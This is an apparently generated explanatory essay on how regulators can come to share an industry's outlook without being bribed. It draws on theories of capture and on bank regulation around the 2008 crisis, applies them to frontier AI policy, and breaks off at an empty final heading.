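# Cultural and Cognitive Capture of Regulators in Frontier AI Policy

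## What does it mean for a regulator to be captured without being bribed?

Regulatory capture is the process by which an industry influences regulation, or the officials who apply it, to its own advantage. Economists long attributed it to money, votes and jobs. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, some economists and lawyers argued that bank regulators had favoured the banks partly because they had come to think like bankers. This is usually called cognitive or cultural capture. Critics now raise the same concern about governments and the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

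Suppose two officials in a technology ministry each strike out a draft rule requiring AI companies to submit new models to outside testers before release. The first has an understanding with one of the companies that a well-paid job is waiting for him. The second has no such prospect and would refuse one. She has spent two years in meetings with the companies' engineers, likes them, trusts them over critics who have never trained a model, and now believes that outside testing causes delay without making anyone safer. The companies gain as much from her decision as from his. Conflict-of-interest rules could catch the first official, but an audit of the second would find nothing, and she may be right about testing.

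### Regulation as a purchase

The first official fits the theory of the Chicago economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its regulation, and that the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. The state can tax, forbid and compel, which no firm can do, and an industry may want it to provide cash, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or enforce prices. Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. In return for such favors, the industry gives political parties votes and resources, such as campaign contributions. The public seldom opposes this effectively, because each citizen loses too little to bother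 learning about the policy and fighting it. The oil import quotas of the time cost American consumers some $5 billion a year. Stigler thought refiners preferred the quotas to a cash subsidy because they would have had to share the cash with every newcomer to the business. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article that made the idea famous.

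Officials' beliefs play almost no part in Stigler's account. Many economists had denounced the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator of railroads and trucking, for favouring the railroads. Stigler compared this to criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. He thought preaching to the commissioners would achieve nothing unless the Commission's political support changed.

In 1892, by contrast, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to press for the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the older it grew the more it would incline to "the business and railroad view of things". *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) treats this letter as an early hint of the idea of cultural capture. It also warns against relying on the letter, as generations of scholars have, because it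 is a prediction by one man with a stake in the outcome and not evidence of what the Commission later did.

### A definition with a high bar

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss wrote their definition of capture because they thought commentators were finding it everywhere on thin evidence. They define it as the result or process by which an industry, through its own "intent and action", "consistently or repeatedly" steers regulation, "in law or application", away from the public interest and towards its own interests.

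The last phrase covers legislatures as well as agencies, and weak enforcement as well as weak rules. Because the definition requires repetition, one friendly decision is weak evidence of capture, and a single deleted rule would not make either of the two officials above a case of it. "Regulated industry" is shorthand, since Carpenter and Moss accept that a trade union or an activist group could also distort regulation to serve its own interests.

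"Public interest" is the hardest term to define. Some scholars would measure it by what democratic majorities repeatedly choose, others by the calculations of welfare economics. Carpenter and Moss leave that choice open but ask anyone who alleges capture to give an account of the public interest specific enough for others to prove wrong. In ProMarket, Carpenter has suggested using, as one practical measure, the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This measure is of limited use for frontier AI because the United States and the United Kingdom have little national legislation on it against which to judge an official's conduct.

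The clause on intent and action does the most to narrow the definition. An industry may benefit from a regulation through coincidence, official error or bureaucratic drift, or because a rule that serves the public also suits the firms. None of these counts as capture. The clause also matters for the second official. If the intellectual climate shifts and officials shift with it, Carpenter and Moss see no capture unless the shift harms the public and firms deliberately caused it. They concede that such a strict test will miss some real cases, but accept this because they consider false alarms far more common.

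On this view, capture comes in degrees. In strong capture, regulation does net harm, and the public would be better off with no regulation or with a wholly new policy and agency. In weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with none. The distinction depends on the effect on the public, not the official's motive, so an agency that acted purely for the industry could still be weakly captured if its rules did more good than harm. Case studies in Carpenter and Moss's volume, covering agencies from the Food and Drug Administration to the Department of Transportation, found capture that was far from complete.

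In Stigler's account, industries wanted more regulation to keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which firms make regulation less strict than the legislature intended or than the public interest would recommend. They think cultural influence is better suited to weakening rules than to creating entry barriers, because a whole industry can agree on a message of lower costs, whereas an entry barrier helps some firms and hurts others. Corrosive capture also complicates the distinction between strong and weak capture, which depends on comparing the regulation with no regulation. If the alleged harm is that officials never wrote a rule, there is nothing to compare. One then has to ask what rule a disinterested official would have written, which is much more speculative.

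### A state of mind and a social route to it

Cognitive capture describes the second official's state of mind. In 2008 the economist Willem Buiter applied the term to the US Federal Reserve, which he accused of excessive sensitivity to Wall Street's concerns. His *Lessons from the North Atlantic financial crisis* (2008) traced the condition back two decades. By this he meant that officials come to share the aims of the industry they oversee, and its picture of the world, "as if by osmosis". An official who takes on an industry's perception of reality accepts its account of the facts, for example that outside tests find little, while one who takes on its objectives comes to see a delayed product launch as a public misfortune.

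Cultural capture is one route to cognitive capture. The law professor James Kwak coined the label for influence that works through shared and mostly unspoken understandings of the world. His *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) traces it to group identity, status and personal relationships, none of which bears on the merits of a proposal. In the example, the two years of meetings, the liking and the trust belong to cultural capture, and the settled belief that outside testing is useless belongs to cognitive capture. Either can occur without the other. A bank examiner may dine with bankers every week and still fine them, and an official may have acquired a company's outlook while working there, years before entering government.

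Many authors use the terms interchangeably. Carpenter and Moss describe cultural influence partly by its result, a regulator who thinks like the regulated and struggles to imagine another approach. Baxter, in *Understanding Regulatory Capture*, writes of "deep" or "cultural" capture without distinguishing them, and applies the idea to regulators and executives who share backgrounds, philosophies and an understanding of the markets. It is still useful to separate a regulator's state of mind from the route that led to it, because they call for different evidence. Diaries and career histories can document the route, but the state of mind has to be inferred from what an official says and decides.

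It is less clear that either counts as "capture" in Carpenter and Moss's sense. Kwak admits this, treating cultural capture both as one possible cause of capture in the strict sense and as a form of influence that operates where the industry's position is a plausible reading of the public interest and no policy is clearly best. In those cases the official has favoured the industry, but nobody can show that the public is worse off. An official can therefore be cognitively captured while the regulation she administers is not, perhaps because her colleagues outvote her or because the industry's view happens to be correct.

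Cultural capture is easy to confuse with material capture and with lobbying. In material capture, as with the first official, the regulator acts out of self-interest, whether for money, campaign support or a future job. Lobbying is something firms do, while capture is a condition of the official. Most lobbying captures nobody, and Kwak considers it uncontroversial that interest groups should try to convince regulators with argument and evidence.

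Ideology explains the decision of an official who opposed state testing of private products long before she met anyone from an AI company. Her decision pleases the companies, but they did not produce the belief behind it. Kwak thinks this explanation leaves open where the belief came from, since the daily work of an agency exposes its staff to some influences far more than to others.

Information capture is influence gained by controlling, selecting or flooding the information officials use to make decisions. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner, whose work Kwak cites, used the term for a tactic that American administrative law encourages. Agencies must consider every submission, so an interest group can swamp them with complex material. An official in this position may still think independently but be working from bad material, in which case better information would, in principle, change her decision.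 A cognitively captured official would tend to discount the same information because of who supplied it. In practice the two kinds of capture overlap, because people who hear from one side for long enough tend to adopt its assumptions. It is also hard to distinguish any form of capture from honest persuasion, because that requires showing that a belief came from industry influence and not from evidence, ideology or politics. This difficulty is called the identification problem.

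### Why the idea has reached AI

Few people outside the companies that train frontier models can build such systems or fully inspect them. Training one takes money, computing equipment and specialist staff that hardly any public body has, and the developer decides how much outsiders see of the model and the data behind it. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), capture becomes more likely in sectors that combine rapid innovation, an information gap between industry and regulators, and a high concentration of resources. AI has all three, but its regulators may still resist capture.

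Writers on AI have often been quicker to infer capture. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023), an early application of the idea to language models, recognises a cultural dimension of capture, consisting of intellectual, ideological or political dominance. But its most recent example of capture is a white paper in which OpenAI urged European regulators to interpret the rules on high-risk general-purpose systems narrowly. Under the definitions above, this is lobbying, because the white paper shows what one company wanted but not that regulators gave way or that the public lost.

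Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, comes closer to the cultural question with a thematic analysis of the AI hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and Leach traces how their accounts of what AI is and does supported some forms of governance and discredited others. The analysis is good evidence about who framed the discussion, but it cannot establish what senators believed before the hearings.

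People with opposing political aims also make the charge of capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that capture "need not be a corrupt" process and cites the risk of it as one argument against a central government regulator for AI. Baxter had observed the same pattern in banking, where people who want more regulation and people who want less both blame capture for results they dislike.

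He also doubts that regulators should keep their distance. Regulators of a complicated industry need its expertise, and the fewer resources they have, the more they must depend on the firms they supervise. Part of his case rests on banks' public functions, such as carrying out monetary policy, which have no close parallel among AI companies, but his point about expertise applies to AI as well. Buiter describes a tradeoff at the Federal Reserve, which knew more about banks than its European counterparts did because it supervised them, but was exposed to capture by the same closeness. A government body that tests frontier models faces a similar choice.

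### Who counts as a regulator

Five official bodies matter most in the two countries:

- **Congress**, the US legislature, writes federal law and questions company executives in public hearings.
- **OSTP**, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, advises the president.
- **CAISI**, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests frontier models for the US federal government and was formerly the US AI Safety Institute.
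- **DSIT**, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, leads on AI policy in the UK government.
- **UK AISI**, the AI Security Institute, tests frontier models for the UK government and was formerly the AI Safety Institute.

Neither country has a single regulator for frontier AI, so "regulator" has to cover ministers, legislators and advisers as well as agency staff. This is consistent with the theory, since Carpenter and Moss count both capture of the legislature and capture of an agency, and Kwak says his concepts could apply to other parts of government.

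The wider meaning makes the charge harder to prove. Elected politicians are supposed to act on the views of the people who voted for them, and some of those people want an AI industry with few rules. Carpenter and Moss consider deregulation less likely to meet their definition when it happens through electorally sanctioned means than when an agency begins it on its own. To show that a legislator or minister who sides with the developers has been captured, a critic therefore has to rule out that the politician is doing what he told voters he would do.

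## How does an official come to see things as the industry does?

An official whose opinion changes after she takes up the job needs a different explanation from a politician who campaigned for light rules and brought that opinion into office. Engstrom (2013) describes this kind of change as a "creeping colonization of ideas", by which an industry can "somehow" convince regulators to think like it.

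Kwak tried to explain the "somehow" by describing how group identity, status and personal relationships can each independently make an official more willing to adopt a position. He imagines a civil servant meeting a lawyer for a Wall Street bank. The two may have attended the same law school, the lawyer may earn several times as much, and their children may go to school together.

### Identity

People treat members of their own group better than outsiders, even when the groups are arbitrary. Experimenters study this by sorting strangers into "minimal groups", at random or by some trivial trait, and having them divide money or play games with one another. In an experiment by Yan Chen and Sherry Xin Li, which Kwak cites, participants gave more money to members of their own group, rewarded them more readily and punished them less. In another experiment, participants trusted members of their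 own group more and were more trustworthy towards them.

The effect also appears in real groups. Researchers ran a trust experiment with trainee officers in the Swiss military who had been randomly assigned to platoons, and found more trust and trustworthiness within platoons than between them. The random assignment means the officers had not chosen to be with people they already trusted.

Kwak thinks identity could affect regulation in two ways. An official may identify with one side of a dispute, or with the people who speak for it, and so give more credence to what they tell her. She may also see her own job in a way that happens to suit the industry. His example is a federal rule that classed late fees on credit cards as "interest", which freed national banks from other states' limits on those fees. One argument for the rule is that it makes credit cheaper. An official who sees herself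 as a steward of efficient markets will be more open to this argument than one who sees herself as a defender of ordinary people against large companies, although both want ordinary people to be better off.

It is uncertain how far the experiments apply to a ministry. They measure generosity and trust with modest sums of money, whereas what matters in a ministry is whether an official believes a technical claim. Kwak considers conscious favouritism unlikely but expects officials to trust information more when it comes from their own group. This is plausible, but the minimal-group experiments do not test it. Officials also belong to several groups at once, and according to social identity theory, the group most prominent in a given setting guides their behaviour. In a meeting with a company, that may well be the civil service. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the staff of the Environmental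 Protection Agency, many of whom joined to protect the environment from industrial firms. The effect could also be larger in a ministry than in the experiments, because experimenters create a minimal group in minutes, while officials and company staff may have shared a profession for decades.

### Status

Deferring to someone with a relevant qualification is often sensible, so researchers have looked for deference without that justification. Sheryl Ball and Catherine Eckel gave participants a trivia quiz and named some of them "stars", supposedly for their scores but in fact more or less at random. They then had the participants play an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Proposers made better offers to stars.

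One objection is that the other players may have thought that people who do well in quizzes deserve more, or would hold out for more. Kwak replies that people would still be carrying status from one field into an unrelated one. In other experiments, high-status players did better in a market even when everyone could see that the status was assigned at random.

People also copy those of higher status, which is closer to what capture requires. Cagri Kumru and Lise Vesterlund found that low-status participants tended to follow high-status participants who gave to a cause first, while the reverse was less common. Kwak suggests that people may treat a high-status person's behaviour as a command, or may want status and hope to gain it by acting and thinking like those who have it. In the second case, an official adopts a theory partly because high-status people believe it.

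Status has most influence where people find it hard to learn for themselves, and officials dealing with a new technology are in that position. But the experimenters made status irrelevant to the task, whereas it is usually relevant in a ministry. A company's chief scientist probably knows more about her field than the official across the table, and an observer cannot easily tell how much the official is deferring to her knowledge and how much to her fame or salary. Industries can also lose their prestige. In an interview with ProMarket, Kwak said that people had become more cynical about finance since the crash, and that he suspected cultural capture had become somewhat less common there.

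### Relationships

In November 2009 the financial blogger Steve Randy Waldman attended a meeting at the US Treasury. He wrote afterwards that he had left with more sympathy for the officials, and added, "I have been corrupted, a little." Kwak, who went to a similar briefing a few months later, notes that attendees received nothing of material value except cookies. Here officials won over a critic, but Kwak expects companies to have the same effect on officials. People care what others think of them, particularly those they will meet again, so they find it harder to make decisions that hurt those people.

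The experimental evidence comes largely from trust games. One player hands over some money, the experimenter increases it, and the other player decides how much to give back. When Edward Glaeser and colleagues had college students play such a game, the amount returned depended partly on how closely connected the two players were. Steven Tadelis found that players cooperated less when their partners could not see what they had done. He shuffled the pairs at random, so players had no lasting reputation to protect and were probably concerned only with how they looked to their partners.

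A study of supermarket cashiers found peer pressure in an ordinary workplace. A cashier's productivity depended on that of the colleagues who could watch her from directly behind, but only if their shifts overlapped enough for them to meet often. Officials and company representatives also meet repeatedly and see what each other does. But this pressure need not favour the company, because an official's own colleagues are watching too. In one of the experiments Kwak cites, players behaved more aggressively in front of their own group and more deferentially in front of the other group. An official might therefore be firmer at the ministry with colleagues present than alone at the company's offices.

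Kwak accepts that in principle relationships could favour any side, but he gives two reasons why they usually favour industry. First, officials and company staff often belong to the same social circles. In Lake Charles, Louisiana, an employee of the Minerals Management Service, then the federal agency for offshore drilling, said that almost all its inspectors had worked for oil companies on the platforms they now inspected, and that some had been friends with company staff all their lives. Such ties affect even officials who would never take an industry job. Second, companies can keep up contact for longer. Campaign groups can attract attention while an issue is in the news, but few can visit officials month after month. Early in 2011, the head of the US derivatives regulator estimated that large institutions and corporations accounted for more than 90 per cent of the 475 meetings the agency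 had held in five months.

### When these influences matter most

Identity, status and relationships affect people in every period and every agency, so they cannot by themselves explain why officials yield to one industry and resist another. Kwak recognises this and lists five conditions under which he expects cultural capture to matter most:

- The officials closely resemble the industry's representatives.
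- The industry has a notable social purpose with which officials can identify.
- The industry has high social, cultural or intellectual status.
- Officials and industry staff have many social connections.
- The issues are technically complex, and it is unclear who would gain from each policy.

The first four conditions strengthen the three influences, and the fifth increases an official's need to rely on them. An official who can check a claim herself has less reason to care who made it. Kwak based the list on the psychology and the example of finance. He did not compare many agencies to see whether those that met more of the conditions were friendlier to industry.

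He adds that industries may treat material and cultural influence as alternatives. Bribes would be the simplest and surest method if they were legal, so cultural influence becomes more important as the law and public scrutiny make bribery and similar practices harder. Cultural capture should therefore make up a larger share of capture in countries with strict conflict-of-interest rules, though not necessarily because there is more capture overall.

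In the interview with ProMarket, Kwak named technology as a likely case of cultural capture, because people see it as the future and find it hard to understand. He would not say the same of coal mining. But he added that technology firms often face powerful opponents. Telecommunications companies, for example, opposed them when they campaigned for net neutrality, the rule that network operators must treat all internet traffic alike. Officials who hear from two rich and well-informed industries are in a better position than those who hear from one. AI is clearly technically complex, but it is less obvious how far it meets the other conditions.

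### Too much information

An official immune to all these social influences could still end up favouring the industry because of how information reaches her. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how this can happen in American rulemaking, using mainly the Environmental Protection Agency's rules on pollution and toxic substances as examples.

Most institutions make people edit what they submit. Appeal courts limit the length of briefs, and trial judges can exclude evidence that wastes time. American agencies must consider every submission, without such limits, and the burden of reading falls on them rather than the sender. Judicial review of rules also encourages participants to submit too much information rather than too little. Wagner calls this "filter failure". Companies that can afford to do so send letters, technical comments, follow-up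 memoranda and petitions throughout the life of a rule.

This overloads the agency's staff, but Wagner is more concerned about the other participants. Public-interest groups must read the same material with far fewer experts. As the issues become more technical, these groups also find it harder to explain to donors and journalists what is at stake, so taking part takes more effort and brings less benefit. Some drop out, occasionally halfway through. The agency then loses the people who would have pointed out which industry claims were weak or irrelevant, and the remaining threat of a lawsuit comes mostly from companies. Wagner thinks this pressure probably affects at least some of the choices in the final rule, even if officials don't accept every industry comment.

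Wagner says officials can come to see things as the industry does even when they are determined to resist its pressure, and even when the companies are not trying to manipulate anyone. Some of her cases therefore fall outside Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires the industry to intend the result. For example, if companies answered an agency's questions at length and their critics ran out of money, the agency might write a rule that is worse for the public, even though no company had set out to get it.

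Her account also depends on the duty to consider all comments and on the courts that enforce that duty. The account applies less directly to officials who write voluntary guidance or advise a minister, since they can ignore a long submission without being sued. They may still hear from fewer critics if taking part is expensive.

### When the agency can learn only from the firm

Wagner's agency has more information than it can handle. The political scientist Nolan McCarty modelled an agency with too little in *The Regulation and Self-Regulation of a Complex Industry* (2017). In his model, the policy area is so complex that only the firm knows what different policies would do. A legislature decides whether to let the agency regulate the firm. The agency cannot build its own expertise and learns only by monitoring the firm's efforts to regulate itself.

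McCarty's main result is that outcomes become more biased towards the firm's preferences as the policy becomes more complex. In the model, the firm has this advantage without bribing or charming anyone, because the agency depends on it for knowledge.

In the same model, a firm invests less in regulating itself when the agency's preferences differ from its own, because it fears that the agency will use what it learns to impose a policy the firm dislikes. An agency with a reputation for toughness may therefore learn less than a friendly one, which gives even a public-spirited legislature some reason to tolerate some closeness between agency and firm. Tai, in *Regulatory Capture and Quality*, reaches a related conclusion from a model in which an industry can shift an official's preferences. Some of the industry's efforts to win her over also produce useful information, and the industry produces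 more of it when it has a chance of succeeding. Shielding officials from all such influence could therefore leave them less well informed.

These results assume that the agency cannot find out for itself. McCarty discussed agency capacity in an earlier chapter, *Complexity, capacity, and capture* (2013), which describes the debate on financial reform after the 2007 crisis. Some reformers wanted to break up large banks, and others wanted the government to leave the market's structure alone. The compromise kept the structure and gave regulators more powers and resources. That makes sense only if money and staff can reduce an agency's dependence on the industry. If knowledge comes only from doing the industry's work, a larger budget will help less.

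### A regulator who cannot admit she is lost

Everyone knows that McCarty's agency is ignorant, but a regulator who hides her ignorance causes a different problem. Hakenes and Schnabel (2013) model this in *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication*, drawing on the economist Martin Hellwig's idea that banks' sophisticated risk models had so impressed regulators that the regulators lost sight of the banks' private interests. Everyone in the model is rational, and the regulator wants to make the right decision.

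The model has one bank and one regulator. A bank may be good or bad, and only the bank knows which. In the paper's numerical example, half of all banks are good. A good bank has a 20 per cent chance of failing and a bad bank an 80 per cent chance. Strict regulation costs society 4.4 units, and a failure under loose regulation costs 10. Leaving a good bank alone therefore has an expected cost of 2, which is less than 4.4, while leaving a bad bank alone has an expected cost of 8. A bank of unknown type has an expected cost of 5, so a regulator with no further information would regulate it. She will spare a bank only if she thinks the probability that it is good is at least

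φ̄ = (1 − p_B − C_reg / C_crisis) / (p_G − p_B) = (1 − 0.2 − 0.44) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.6,

where p_G and p_B are the chances that a good and a bad bank survive, and C_reg and C_crisis are the two social costs.

The bank tries to persuade the regulator. Hakenes and Schnabel represent its possible arguments as balls in an urn, green for arguments against regulation and red for arguments in favour. A good bank's urn is 80 per cent green and a bad bank's is 20 per cent green. For a fee, the bank can draw a ball, look at it and either show it to the regulator or put it back and draw again. The regulator sees only the ball the bank chooses to show. A green ball is still some evidence in the bank's favour, because a bad bank has to search longer to find one and is more likely to give up.

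Each argument also has a level of complexity between 0 and 1. The bank in the example can understand, and so produce, arguments up to 0.7. The regulator ignores arguments below a minimum complexity. Complex arguments are no truer than simple ones, but a higher minimum leaves fewer usable balls in the urn, which makes the search more expensive, especially for bad banks. The bank searches only when a draw costs less than κ × p × (S − k₀), where κ is its gain from escaping regulation, p is the share of green balls, S is the limit of its understanding and k₀ is the regulator's minimum. With a minimum of 0.432, a good bank needs about 5 draws on average and a bad one about 19. Enough bad banks give up that 60 per cent of the banks with an acceptable argument are good, which is just enough to persuade the regulator.

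Suppose that half of all regulators are experts who understand everything, while the rest understand arguments only up to 0.5. If a regulator with limited understanding can admit it, no harm follows. She tells the bank that she will ignore anything above 0.5 and lowers her minimum from 0.432 to 0.232, the same amount by which her limit falls short of the bank's. The search is then as hard for the bank as before, and her decisions are as good as the expert's.

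The result changes if the regulator's future salary depends on how sophisticated she appears. An expert would either accept a complex argument or refute it. A regulator who rejects it without refuting it reveals that she did not understand it, so she approves it. A bank that draws a flawed argument (a red ball) with a complexity above 0.5 can therefore present it and hope that she cannot tell it from a sound one (a green ball). Bad banks do this most because most of their arguments are flawed.

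Putting the paper's example values into its formulas gives these results:

| Regulator | Minimum complexity | Bad banks that escape regulation | Good banks among those that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, when all regulators are experts | 0.432 | 66% | 60% |
| Limited, and admits it | 0.232 | 66% | 60% |
| Expert, when limited regulators bluff | 0.327 | 66% | 60% |
| Limited, and bluffs | 0.327 | 95% | 51% |

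The bluffing regulator spares nearly every bad bank, and the banks she spares are hardly better than a random selection. This gets worse as banks become more sophisticated. Once a bank's understanding reaches about 0.94, she understands none of the arguments she accepts.

A later crisis will not reliably expose a regulator who bluffs. In this example, the banks that an expert spares fail 44 per cent of the time and those that a bluffer spares fail 49 per cent, so one failure is weak evidence of whether an expert or a bluffer approved the bank. Hakenes and Schnabel find that only some limited regulators bluff when their reputation matters less to them.

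The result disappears if regulators can admit ignorance without damaging their careers, if they understand as much as the banks do, or if the rules are simple enough that the argument never becomes complex. The model also leaves out rival experts. An expert who could explain to the regulator that the ball was red would make bluffing much riskier for the bank. Hakenes and Schnabel chose the numbers to illustrate how such capture could happen. They did not estimate them from real banks, so the model doesn't show how often it happens.

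This regulator is also a poor example of cognitive capture, because she has not adopted the bank's view of reality. If she is as rational as the model assumes, she knows that many of the banks she spares are bad but approves them for the sake of her salary. Her motive is then material, although the bank pays her nothing.

### How the routes reinforce one another

Social influences matter more when the issues are complex. According to Kwak, officials who cannot easily compare arguments rely on substitutes, such as how far they trust the speaker or how distinguished the speaker's academic background is. The flood of information that Wagner describes has the same effect, because people with limited time look for shortcuts. When public-interest groups drop out of a proceeding, the official also loses regular contact with critics, and more of her working relationships are with the industry. The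 agency that McCarty describes has another reason to stay on good terms with the firm, because it may learn less if the relationship sours. And a regulator who is afraid of looking ignorant will worry most about how she looks to people whose opinion she values.

Kwak uses the theory of cognitive dissonance to connect these influences with self-interest. People find it uncomfortable to act against their beliefs, and they can reduce the discomfort by changing the belief. An official may think her job is to protect ordinary people and that banks harm them. If she sides with the banks to advance her career, she will feel the conflict. But if she comes to believe that free markets are good for ordinary people, she can make the same decisions with a clear conscience. People she likes and admires already hold that view. The bluffing regulator could change her beliefs in the same way. After approving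 many arguments she did not understand, she might find it easier to believe that they were sound.

An official who adopts an industry's ideas partly for the status they carry may side with it for longer than one who does so out of self-interest. Kwak points out that the self-interested official would still accept a better offer from someone else. The other official may not know why she holds her beliefs, and neither a better offer nor a good argument is likely to change her mind.

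## What did the 2008 financial crisis show about this kind of capture?

Most writers who believe that officials can come to think like an industry cite the bank regulators of the years around 2008. Those regulators left an unusually full record. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, publishes transcripts of its policy meetings after five years, and one of its bank examiners secretly recorded her colleagues. The record shows that many officials held views that suited the banks, but it provides much less evidence of where those views came from.

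### Buiter's charge at Jackson Hole

Buiter (2008), in *Central banks and financial crises*, made the charge of cognitive capture in front of the people he was accusing. He presented the paper in August 2008 at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, where the Fed's Kansas City branch hosts an annual symposium for central bankers and economists. It compared how the Fed, the European Central Bank and the Bank of England had handled the first year of the crisis. Buiter thought the Bank of England had managed the early months worst. But he judged that the Fed had done most to encourage the next crisis, by protecting banks from the results of their own recklessness. He cited these decisions, among others:

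- The Fed had cut its main interest rate by 3.25 percentage points since August 2007, including an emergency cut of 0.75 points in January 2008. Buiter thought the only news behind the emergency cut was a fall in share prices, which may have begun with a French bank selling off a rogue trader's positions.
- It lent to securities dealers against assets that were hard to sell, and left the valuation of those assets to clearing banks acting for the borrowers.
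- It lent $29 billion to rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns through JPMorgan Chase. Only $1 billion of JPMorgan's money stood to be lost before the Fed's, and Bear's shareholders still received $10 a share.
- It gave investment banks access to its loans without imposing the rules that commercial banks accept in return.

In each case Buiter believed that the Fed had better options. It could have lent against Bear's securities at punishingly low valuations, for example, which would have stopped a general collapse in prices and left Bear to survive or fail. He thought the Fed had passed over such options because it "listens to Wall Street and believes what it hears", including exaggerated claims about how much Wall Street's troubles would damage the wider economy. At the Atlanta Fed's *2013 Financial Markets Conference*, he said that a regulator absorbs such views through social and working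 contact with the firms.

This argument infers a state of mind from a set of decisions, which Buiter knew was difficult. Falling share prices make households poorer and can be an early sign of a weak economy, so even a central bank with no special concern for Wall Street would cut rates in response. Buiter thought the Fed had cut further than either reason could justify, but he based this on reading the data as a historian would and did not estimate the excess. He also conceded that the lending facilities he wanted for investment banks did not exist when Bear collapsed.

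His paper gives other explanations for the same decisions. He wrote that the Fed feared politicians would take away its limited independence, and that its economists overestimated the effect of house prices on the economy. American law also requires the Fed to pursue maximum employment alongside stable prices, whereas the other two central banks must put stable prices first. One would therefore expect the Fed to cut rates further in a downturn even if its officials had no contact with bankers.

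Buiter's comparison of the three central banks is of limited help in explaining capture. He noted that the Fed supervised banks while the European Central Bank did not, and that the European Central Bank seemed less moved by the industry's pleading. Yet he suspected it of subsidising Spanish banks by overvaluing the collateral for their loans. People involved in the loans had told him it never valued Spanish mortgages below 95 cents on the euro. If he was right, a central bank can favour banks without the close contact he blamed for the Fed's behaviour.

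### The reply

One of the paper's two discussants was Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice chair of the Fed. Blinder (2009), in *Central Banks and Financial Crises*, summed up Buiter's critique as a claim that the Fed was both too soft-hearted and muddled in its thinking. He remarked that Buiter treated the financial community's praise for the Fed as a symptom of the problem. This makes the charge hard to refute, because banks would also praise a central bank that handled a crisis well.

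Blinder gave the Fed high marks. He told a version of the story of the Dutch boy and the dike in which the boy decides not to plug the leak because that would only encourage careless building, and the flood drowns everyone. Blinder could accept that the Fed's loans had helped people who deserved to lose money and still defend the loans, by arguing that refusing to help would have hurt many more people who didn't deserve it.

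*Deep questions from Jackson Hole* (2008), a post on the Atlanta Fed's Macroblog, called Buiter's critique and Blinder's defence equally forthright. Other reactions were sharper. Frederic Mishkin, a Fed governor, spoke of "unguided missiles", according to Naked Capitalism's *Buiter Provokes Wrath at Jackson Hole* (2008). Buiter wrote in the acknowledgements to his revised paper that Blinder had shown one can be very funny and quite wrong.

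The revised version of Buiter's paper is dated 14 September 2008, one day before Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. The severity of the recession makes it harder to argue that the Fed had believed an exaggerated account of the danger. The crisis did not settle Buiter's stronger argument, that the Fed should have lent on tougher terms. But it showed that an official can share an industry's view of a risk and be right, or at least less wrong than the critics.

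### Cognitive capture in Britain

Adair Turner, who chaired the Financial Services Authority, then the supervisor of British banks, used the term "cognitive capture" in a 2010 interview with the staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry. He meant the tendency of financial regulators to solve problems together with a bank when they should have been enforcing the rules. Kwak reports the interview and groups Turner's remark with Buiter's account of the Fed.

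Turner's remark carries some weight because heads of regulators seldom say such things. But he had taken over only in September 2008, so he had little earlier record of his own to defend. *How Can We Mitigate Capture in Financial Regulation?* (Pagliari, 2012) records that Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, also called capture one of the major problems leading up to the crisis. King said this in 2011, when the Bank was preparing to take over supervision from Turner's agency, which gave him a reason to think badly of the old arrangements. Working with a firm to solve problems is also not always a failure, since a bank may fix a fault faster when it does not fear a penalty.

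### A regulator takes a side in court

The rule on credit card fees that Kwak uses to illustrate identity began with a lawsuit. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over late fees she said broke California law. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the main regulator of national banks, proposed a rule defining late fees as "interest". Under federal law, this meant Citibank had to obey only the law of South Dakota, where it had placed its card business for the state's favourable regulation. In the Supreme Court, twenty-five states and several consumer organisations supported Smiley, while fifteen states, the American Bankers Association and the OCC supported Citibank. The court ruled for Citibank in 1996. It deferred to the OCC but acknowledged that the agency seemed to have issued the rule because of the litigation.

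The OCC went further in 2003, when it proposed two rules to free national banks from more state laws. It received more than 2,700 comment letters. Most of those that were not form letters opposed the rules, both overall and in every category of respondent except one within the banking industry. The agency changed some details but kept the core of the rules. Wagner's information capture cannot easily explain this outcome, because the critics had not dropped out and the OCC disagreed with them after hearing their objections.

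Kwak accepts that the OCC may simply have read the statute that way, and that the argument about cheaper credit is plausible. But the agency also had a financial motive. National banks paid it fees and could operate under state charters instead, so freedom from state law made the OCC's charter more valuable. In Kwak's account, another federal regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, competed for fee-paying banks even more openly by offering lax regulation. These motives would give officials reason to favour the banks even if they had never come to think like bankers.

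Some decisions from the period are harder to defend as judgments about the public interest. A 1994 law against abusive mortgages covered certain kinds of loan regardless of who made them, yet the Fed decided not to examine nonbank lenders. The Office of Thrift Supervision allowed the lender IndyMac to backdate a capital injection so that it looked healthier than it was. These decisions are better evidence of regulatory failure than Smiley's case, but no better evidence of how the officials had formed their beliefs.

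### Warnings that made no difference

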